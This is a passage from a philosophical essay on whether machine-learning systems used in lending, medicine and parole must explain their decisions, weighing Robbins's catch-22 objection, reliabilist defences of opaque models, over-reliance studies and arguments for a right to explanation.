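The third objection is the "catch" in Robbins's title. In Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*, an airman can leave combat duty if he is insane, but has to ask, and asking proves that he is sane. Robbins sees a similar trap for anyone who wants to use explicable machine learning for a decision that needs an explanation:

1. An explanation gives people control over a decision only if they can check whether its considerations are acceptable.
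2. To check this, they must already know which considerations are acceptable.
3. If they know that, they can write those considerations into an ordinary program.
4. They therefore have no need for machine learning.

Robbins imagines a bank that has spent millions on a powerful lending system that explains its decisions. The system rejects one applicant because he is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. A loan officer sees that these are terrible reasons and overrules it. The system accepts another applicant because she has little debt relative to her savings and a high income relative to her rent, and the officer approves. To judge these reasons, the officer had to know that debt, savings, income and rent are relevant and that height and race are not. Robbins asks why the bank did not simply program those four considerations into the system.

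The third step is the weak point. Recognising a bad consideration is much easier than listing all the good ones, and even a complete list would not show how to weigh them. Suppose one applicant earns four times her rent but owes twice her savings, while another earns twice his rent and owes nothing. The officer may be certain that all these facts are relevant but not know which applicant is more likely to repay. Machine learning can estimate each applicant's chance of repaying from data on past loans.

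A much-discussed medical example makes the gap clearer. In *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, which defends it as a mid-level principle, Adams (2023) retells the example as a hypothetical case. A hospital doctor has to decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat as outpatients. No one at the hospital can estimate the risk of death with much confidence, so a colleague offers a machine-learning model. The model has learned from past cases that patients with asthma are less likely to die of pneumonia. Those patients did die less often, but only because doctors had sent them to intensive care and treated them aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide on admissions might send patients with asthma home.

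Adams based the case on a real model that Rich Caruana and colleagues revisited in 2015. Adams notes that someone with a reasonable knowledge of the lungs would see that asthma should not count as protective. But that knowledge would not enable them to write a program that predicts deaths from pneumonia, and the doctor in the example wanted the model because nobody at the hospital could write one. So a person can make good use of an explanation without already having the rules that would make machine learning redundant.

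Robbins could fairly reply that spotting one bad consideration does not justify the output. Adams adds that the deeper problem with the pneumonia model is that it might have other hidden faults, which a doctor might not recognise even if an explanation revealed them. The reply works best against the part of meaningful human control that involves accepting an output on the strength of its explanation. A person doing that needs to know that the considerations and their weights are sound, which may come close to knowing the rules. But a single bad consideration can be enough for someone to challenge or overrule the output.

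Robbins also discusses considerations that nobody can yet classify as good or bad reasons. If a diagnostic system relied on a very specific eye colour, doctors would not know whether that was a good reason. They could test the link, and if it held up they would have learned something about the disease. Robbins holds that the explanation is useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot justify the diagnosis, and that programmers can add the link to a conventional program once doctors have confirmed it. This may work for one new indicator, but it is less plausible where a prediction depends on hundreds of small effects that matter only in combination.

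Banks and hospitals can also use a model that learns its weights from data but is simple enough to read, rather than an opaque system or handwritten rules. The officer or doctor can then approve the considerations while the data supply the weights. Robbins's discussion of machine learning is mainly about deep learning, where a readable model is hardest to achieve. Robbins (2025) points out in *When is Explainable AI Useful?* that complex models can pick up proxies for race that nobody recognises, so choosing inputs carefully would not remove every problem.

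### How much of accountability is left

All three objections concern explanations of outputs, which are only part of what AI4People meant by explicability. Herzog (2022), in *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine*, uses the full definition, intelligibility together with accountability, and argues that explicable systems strengthen autonomy, beneficence and fairness in medicine. A physician who sees the grounds for a recommendation can disagree with it and choose another treatment, and a patient can choose one that better suits their life. Neither needs a complete list of acceptable considerations to do this, so the catch-22 does not remove these benefits.

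Herzog's comment *On the risk of confusing interpretability with explicability* (2021) had drawn a related distinction. Developers of opaque systems have convenient, partly standardised tools for explaining outputs to users. Models that are interpretable by design often lack such tools, so they can seem less intelligible to users than opaque ones. Herzog calls for better tools for interpretable models and is not replying to Robbins, but the distinction also applies to Robbins's alternative. Robbins describes hand-written rules as "inherently explicable" because the code states the reasons, but users may not understand those reasons. A loan officer who has to defend a lending program's decisions may be unable to follow its several thousand rules, even if they are clear to the programmer who maintains them.

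Robbins says less about who is responsible for the way a system works. In Robbins's argument, explanations matter because they let a human control a decision and so bear moral responsibility for it. If explanations cannot provide that control, it becomes harder to blame a parole board for relying on a score, and Robbins would keep machine learning out of such decisions. But Robbins says control goes "above and beyond" the stipulation that some particular human is responsible, and does not argue against that stipulation. Robbins also accepts that someone can support openness about training data and development without supporting a principle of explicability.

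Replacing the parole score with hand-written rules would let the board see why a prisoner scored eight, but not settle whether the company, the agency or the clerk must answer for a mistake. Responsibility also has to be assigned for systems that Robbins would exempt from giving explanations. During the Copenhagen trial, the alert system processed only about three-quarters of the emergency calls because its servers were too small for the load. Explaining an individual alert would not have revealed this problem, and someone still had to be responsible for fixing it.

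## Whether an accurate system still owes an explanation

Robbins would excuse an AI system from giving explanations when little can go wrong. Other philosophers would excuse it even when the stakes are high, as long as it is accurate enough. They reason that a patient or prisoner most needs the decision to be right, and that giving up accuracy for explanations leads to more wrong decisions.

### The case for reliability

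Defenders of opaque systems argue that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing matters more than a plausible explanation. Medicine offers the best examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also acted on mistaken explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not.

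They add that testing must cover the exact task people will use the system for. They think the pneumonia model was right about patients with asthma, given the intensive care those patients usually received, and that the mistake would be to use its prediction to decide who needs that care. This is a fair account, but a trial of the model's admission decisions might have exposed the mistake only by putting asthma patients at risk. Examining what the model had learned was a safer way to find it.

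Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend opaque medical systems with a theory called computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. A doctor could then trust the chemotherapy dose that a system recommends without knowing how the system calculated it. Evidence of reliability comes from four sources:

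- verification and validation, which compare results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is merely an artefact of the model
- the record of earlier successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

Reliability in this sense requires more than a high test score. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, gives the example of software that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a test and still be unreliable, because experts know that facial structure does not indicate criminality. Experts can easily judge this when the only input is a face. If the input is a full medical record, they need some idea of which parts the system uses, so the system must be somewhat intelligible. Durán and Jongsma seem to recognise this problem. They say their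 theory does not require transparency, but they also propose transparency as a further sign of reliability and at one point call it necessary.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that a reliable result justifies a belief but not yet an action. Suppose a system reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, and another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both are putting safety first, and the prediction doesn't show which of them is right. Doctors still have to discuss the options with patients, which requires them to explain the treatments rather than the algorithm.

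Accuracy does not guarantee fairness, and people often want explanations to find discrimination. Krishnan (2020) replies in *Against Interpretability* that interpretability is only one means to such ends, and that treating it as the goal rules out other solutions. As Buijsman summarises the argument, people can find bias by comparing a system's results across groups, and often correct it without knowing how the system works.

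Such comparisons can reveal gaps more easily than they can explain them. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, imagine a flu outbreak in which a hospital treats the sickest patients first and refuses Black patients four times as often as white patients. The white patients might be sicker, or the hospital's measure of sickness might miss illness in Black patients. Data on what happened to the refused patients could show which explanation is right. A parole board has no equivalent data on the prisoners it doesn't release, because it can't observe whether they would have reoffended.

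### Outputs that nobody can check

The parole problem is one case of a more general problem, which is that people can measure accuracy only where they can find out the right answer. In 2025, Robbins divided AI outputs into those that people can verify and those that they can't. A biopsy can verify that a mole is cancerous, and the rest of a game can verify that a move was good. Observers thought one of AlphaGo's moves against the Go champion Lee Sedol was strange until it helped win the game. Nobody can verify that a hiring system chose the best candidate, because even if the new employee does well, a rejected applicant might have done better. Robbins also counts generative AI's output as non-verifiable, although people can check the factual claims in a generated text.

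Robbins argues that explanations of verifiable outputs have no ethical value, because people already have control when they can check the output. Non-verifiable outputs can only be judged by the considerations behind them. An explanation would therefore be most valuable for these outputs, but Robbins thinks post-hoc explanations cannot provide what is needed.

Babic and colleagues describe how two common post-hoc methods work. One of them, LIME, can be applied when a bank uses an opaque system to refuse Steve a loan. It builds a simple linear model that produces the same decision for Steve, and reports how much weight that model gives to factors such as income and debt. Another applicant would get a different linear model, because a linear model can approximate the bank's system for cases close to one applicant's but not for all cases.

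The other method, SHAP, uses a technique from game theory for dividing a joint cost. Suppose a taxi costs $10 for Alice alone, $15 for Bob alone and $20 for both. Alice adds $10 to the fare if she comes first and $5 if she joins Bob, so her share is the average, $7.50. Calculated the same way, Bob's share is $12.50. SHAP treats the input variables as the passengers and divides the prediction among them.

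Robbins compares post-hoc explanations to translations from a language that nobody knows. People use machine learning to find patterns too complex to put into words, and the explanation then puts them into words. Nobody can check it against the original pattern, just as someone who knows no German cannot tell whether "have a nice day" is a good translation of a German sentence. Durán and Jongsma similarly argue that heat maps and decision trees look informative, but that the algorithm producing them may be as opaque as the system they are supposed to explain.

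The translation argument is too strong, because people can test an explanation by its consequences. Someone who knows no German can test whether the word on a door means "pull" by pulling. If the explanation is that Steve was refused because of his low income, the bank can raise the income on a copy of his application and run the system again. Researchers can also test some models by changing their internal parts. Buijsman cites work at the AI company Anthropic in which researchers isolated parts of a neural network and changed its output by altering them, though not always in the way they intended. None of these tests shows that an explanation is complete. The income explanation could pass its test and still leave out a combination of factors that acts as a proxy for race.

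Robbins concludes that post-hoc explanations can have epistemic but not ethical value, because even an imperfect explanation can suggest hypotheses to test. But an imperfect explanation can also have ethical value, by prompting an investigation. If an explanation of a loan decision suggests that Steve's address counted against him, the bank can test whether the system penalises his neighbourhood, and stop using the system if it does. Such an explanation cannot show that a system is free of these faults, and Robbins is right to warn against using it that way.

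### Accurate systems and worse decisions

Buijsman challenges the case for reliability by arguing that accuracy alone does not guarantee better outcomes. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, so an accurate system helps only if that person knows when to follow it. The dispatchers in Copenhagen, for example, often did not act on alerts from a model that outperformed them.

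Buijsman reports a similar result from an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023). Participants, who earned more for correct answers, judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, saw the answer of a system that was 86% accurate, and could then change their own. Their accuracy was 55.5% without the system's help and 53.9% with it, and when they disagreed with the system they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

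The small drop in participants' accuracy is odd. Only switching answers could have lowered it, and switching in a random 28% of disagreements should have raised it to about 64%. Perhaps they switched mostly when the system was wrong, or perhaps the two figures cover different judgements. Either way, their accuracy did not improve, even though the system was far more accurate than they were.

People can also rely on a system too much. In a study by Dell'Acqua (2022), as Buijsman describes it, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates using AI. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. They also spent less time and clicked less, which suggests that the more accurate system made them less careful. Experience helped recruiters with the less accurate system but hurt those with the more accurate one.

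Telling people how accurate a system is may not help much. Buijsman cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues (2019) in which participants agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. In a 2023 study of 758 consultants, those who used GPT-4 on business problems it handled poorly did 23% worse than those who didn't use it. Training can even backfire, as the drop was 29% for consultants briefly trained to use GPT-4 and 16% for those without training. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the size of these effects may differ for current systems. But people checking less carefully could still be a problem as long as systems make mistakes that a person is supposed to catch.

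Someone who cares only about outcomes could conclude instead that people should be removed from the decision. If a system judges 86% of reviews correctly and the people it advises judge 54% correctly, the obvious improvement is to use the system alone. Buijsman assumes that people will stay involved, partly because laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems. That assumption is realistic, but where the system does better alone, better outcomes can't be the reason for keeping people involved.

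Buijsman also argues that explanations help people correct mistakes over time. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and the cause was easy to guess from the moon's shape and colour. Subtler errors are harder to diagnose from outputs alone. A person who accepts the facts used in a decision but wants to dispute the reasoning also needs to know what the reasoning was.

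### Which explanations help

The usual methods of explaining AI outputs have mostly failed to help people rely on AI better. Buijsman cites four studies, published between 2020 and 2023, in which feature-importance scores or counterfactuals (statements of what would have changed the output) did little or nothing to improve people's reliance on AI or their performance. Robbins adds a study in which participants had advanced training in mathematics and machine learning, yet SHAP explanations confused them and did not improve their classifications.

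Buijsman does not take this as evidence against explanations. Participants in such studies were also no better at predicting what the system would do with new inputs. Since understanding something normally helps people predict it, Buijsman infers that these methods do not really explain the systems. This is plausible, but it makes the case for explainability hard to refute by experiment, because any explanation that fails to help can be dismissed as not a real explanation.

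Better evidence comes from studies in which explanations did help. Buijsman reports that Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025) fitted their explanations to the task so that people could check the system's answer more easily, and that over-reliance fell and performance improved. Spatola (2024) had people solve reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who got answers alone relied on the chatbot more, and kept doing so after its accuracy dropped.

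These results may support checking outputs more than explaining them. A worked solution to a puzzle lets a person confirm the answer even if the chatbot reached it in some other way. The explanations may therefore have helped people by making outputs easier to verify. If so, the results fit Robbins's account better than they first appear to. But this kind of checking is little help to a parole board, since no worked solution can show that a prisoner will reoffend.

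### What the decision subject can claim

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) gives a reason for a parole board to explain its system's decisions even if the system were accurate enough to eliminate all these problems. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to evaluate its schoolteachers and help decide whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Vredenburgh compares them to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge against him and so cannot obey the rules or contest the verdict.

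Vredenburgh argues that such people lack informed self-advocacy, which combines three abilities. Representation is the ability to tell those who make the rules about one's interests and values. Agency is the ability to plan one's conduct around the rules, and accountability is the ability to challenge mistakes and unfairness afterwards. A prisoner, for example, needs to know what would improve his chances of parole (agency) and to be able to contest an error in his record (accountability).

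For this interest to support a right, it must be important, widely shared and under threat. Explanations must also protect it better than the alternatives do, without imposing burdens that anyone could reasonably reject. Vredenburgh limits the argument to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as courts and major employers. There, it applies to an opaque bureaucracy as much as to an algorithm. Like Robbins, Vredenburgh therefore does not tie the duty to AI, but differs in holding that the explanation is owed to the person subject to the decision.

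Other arguments also look beyond outcomes. Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, holds that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them, which opaque systems may make impossible. Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, argue that a bank employee who endorses an unexplained output acts as an instrument of the system, because the only reason the employee can give for the decision is that the system produced it. A defender of reliability would answer that the system's good track record is also a reason. That may be enough for the employee, but it gives a rejected applicant nothing specific to dispute.

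In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) accepts that explanations would serve fairness and autonomy but doubts that people have a right to them. Taylor's first objection is that perhaps nobody can reliably identify what made the difference to an opaque system's output.

People often want to know more than which factor led to a decision. An applicant who learns that a loan was refused because of a short loan history may ask why loan history matters. A long history might indicate responsible borrowing, or it might only reflect wealth, which would be a less fair basis for the decision. The applicant is asking for a justification, and Taylor compares asking software for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained.

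Taylor's third objection is the burden on banks, hospitals and governments, which would have to open their decision-making to far more scrutiny than they have ever faced in order to provide satisfactory explanations. Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead, but concedes that it is unclear how well this would protect fairness and autonomy. In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Karlan and Kugelberg also reject the right in most cases.

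The second objection is weaker against Vredenburgh, who places the duty to explain on decision-makers, than against people who want the software itself to give reasons. A bank can say why it considers loan history relevant even if its software gives no reasons. Taylor replies that institutions often hide such reasons, but a right to explanation would be meant to prevent that. The first objection is more serious, because a bank cannot disclose what it does not know.

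Babic and colleagues distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of an action. Suppose an opaque system puts a patient, Tom, low in the queue for a kidney. They think post-hoc methods are supposed to reveal the system's motivating reasons but cannot. In their view, Tom is entitled to a justification instead, such as his medical need and chance of a successful transplant compared with those of other patients. They compare this to an appeal court, which examines the reasons a trial judge gave without asking what moved the judge.

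The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a trial judge gives reasons before the appeal, whereas an opaque system's decision may come with none. If a data error put Tom low in the queue, someone could still use the same faulty record to write a respectable justification for his position. That justification wouldn't help Tom much unless he could see the facts behind it and had a chance to correct them.

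### Explaining the decision instead of the system

Buijsman accepts both the outcome-based arguments and those about autonomy and legitimacy, but doubts that anyone can yet explain opaque systems properly. A strict requirement to explain them would therefore keep these systems out of all high-stakes work. General information about a system's goals, accuracy and biases would help people challenge its use, but would not help them challenge its reasoning in a particular case. Buijsman proposes that people must be able to explain the final decision, even if they cannot explain the system that supported it. To make this possible, institutions should avoid systems whose output closely resembles the decision.

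One example is a sepsis diagnosis system that suggests hypotheses to consider and tests that would reduce the uncertainty, instead of giving a patient's risk. Doctors then make the diagnosis from test results they understand, and can explain it without mentioning the AI. They don't have to accept or reject a verdict, although the system still influences what they look for. If it fails to suggest an important test, the doctors' explanation may sound complete and still be wrong.

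In another example, a health insurer's AI system automatically pays claims that score above a threshold and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI assistance. The company tells employees that these are complicated cases, and they approve a sizable portion of them. Anyone whose claim fails can get reasons from the person who rejected it. Buijsman thinks automatic approvals need only be reliable, since nobody needs to contest them. But the system still determines who waits, so it needs the same comparison between groups as the radiology queue. The design also depends on wrong approvals being fairly harmless, as a mistaken insurance payment is compared with a mistaken release from prison.

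Buijsman agrees with Robbins that the decision is what needs explaining, and that current post-hoc methods do not explain it well enough. Both oppose letting an opaque system effectively make a decision that requires reasons. But Robbins recommends avoiding opaque models whenever people need an interpretable result, while Buijsman would use them earlier in the process, to gather evidence or pick out easy cases. Buijsman also expects better explanations of AI systems to improve decisions, whereas Robbins doubts that human language can capture the patterns these systems find.

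Robbins's approach would require the parole board to give up the opaque score. Buijsman's would let it keep an opaque system to suggest what to investigate, such as a disputed appointment or a prisoner's housing after release. The board would then have to reach its own decision from the evidence and give the prisoner its reasons.
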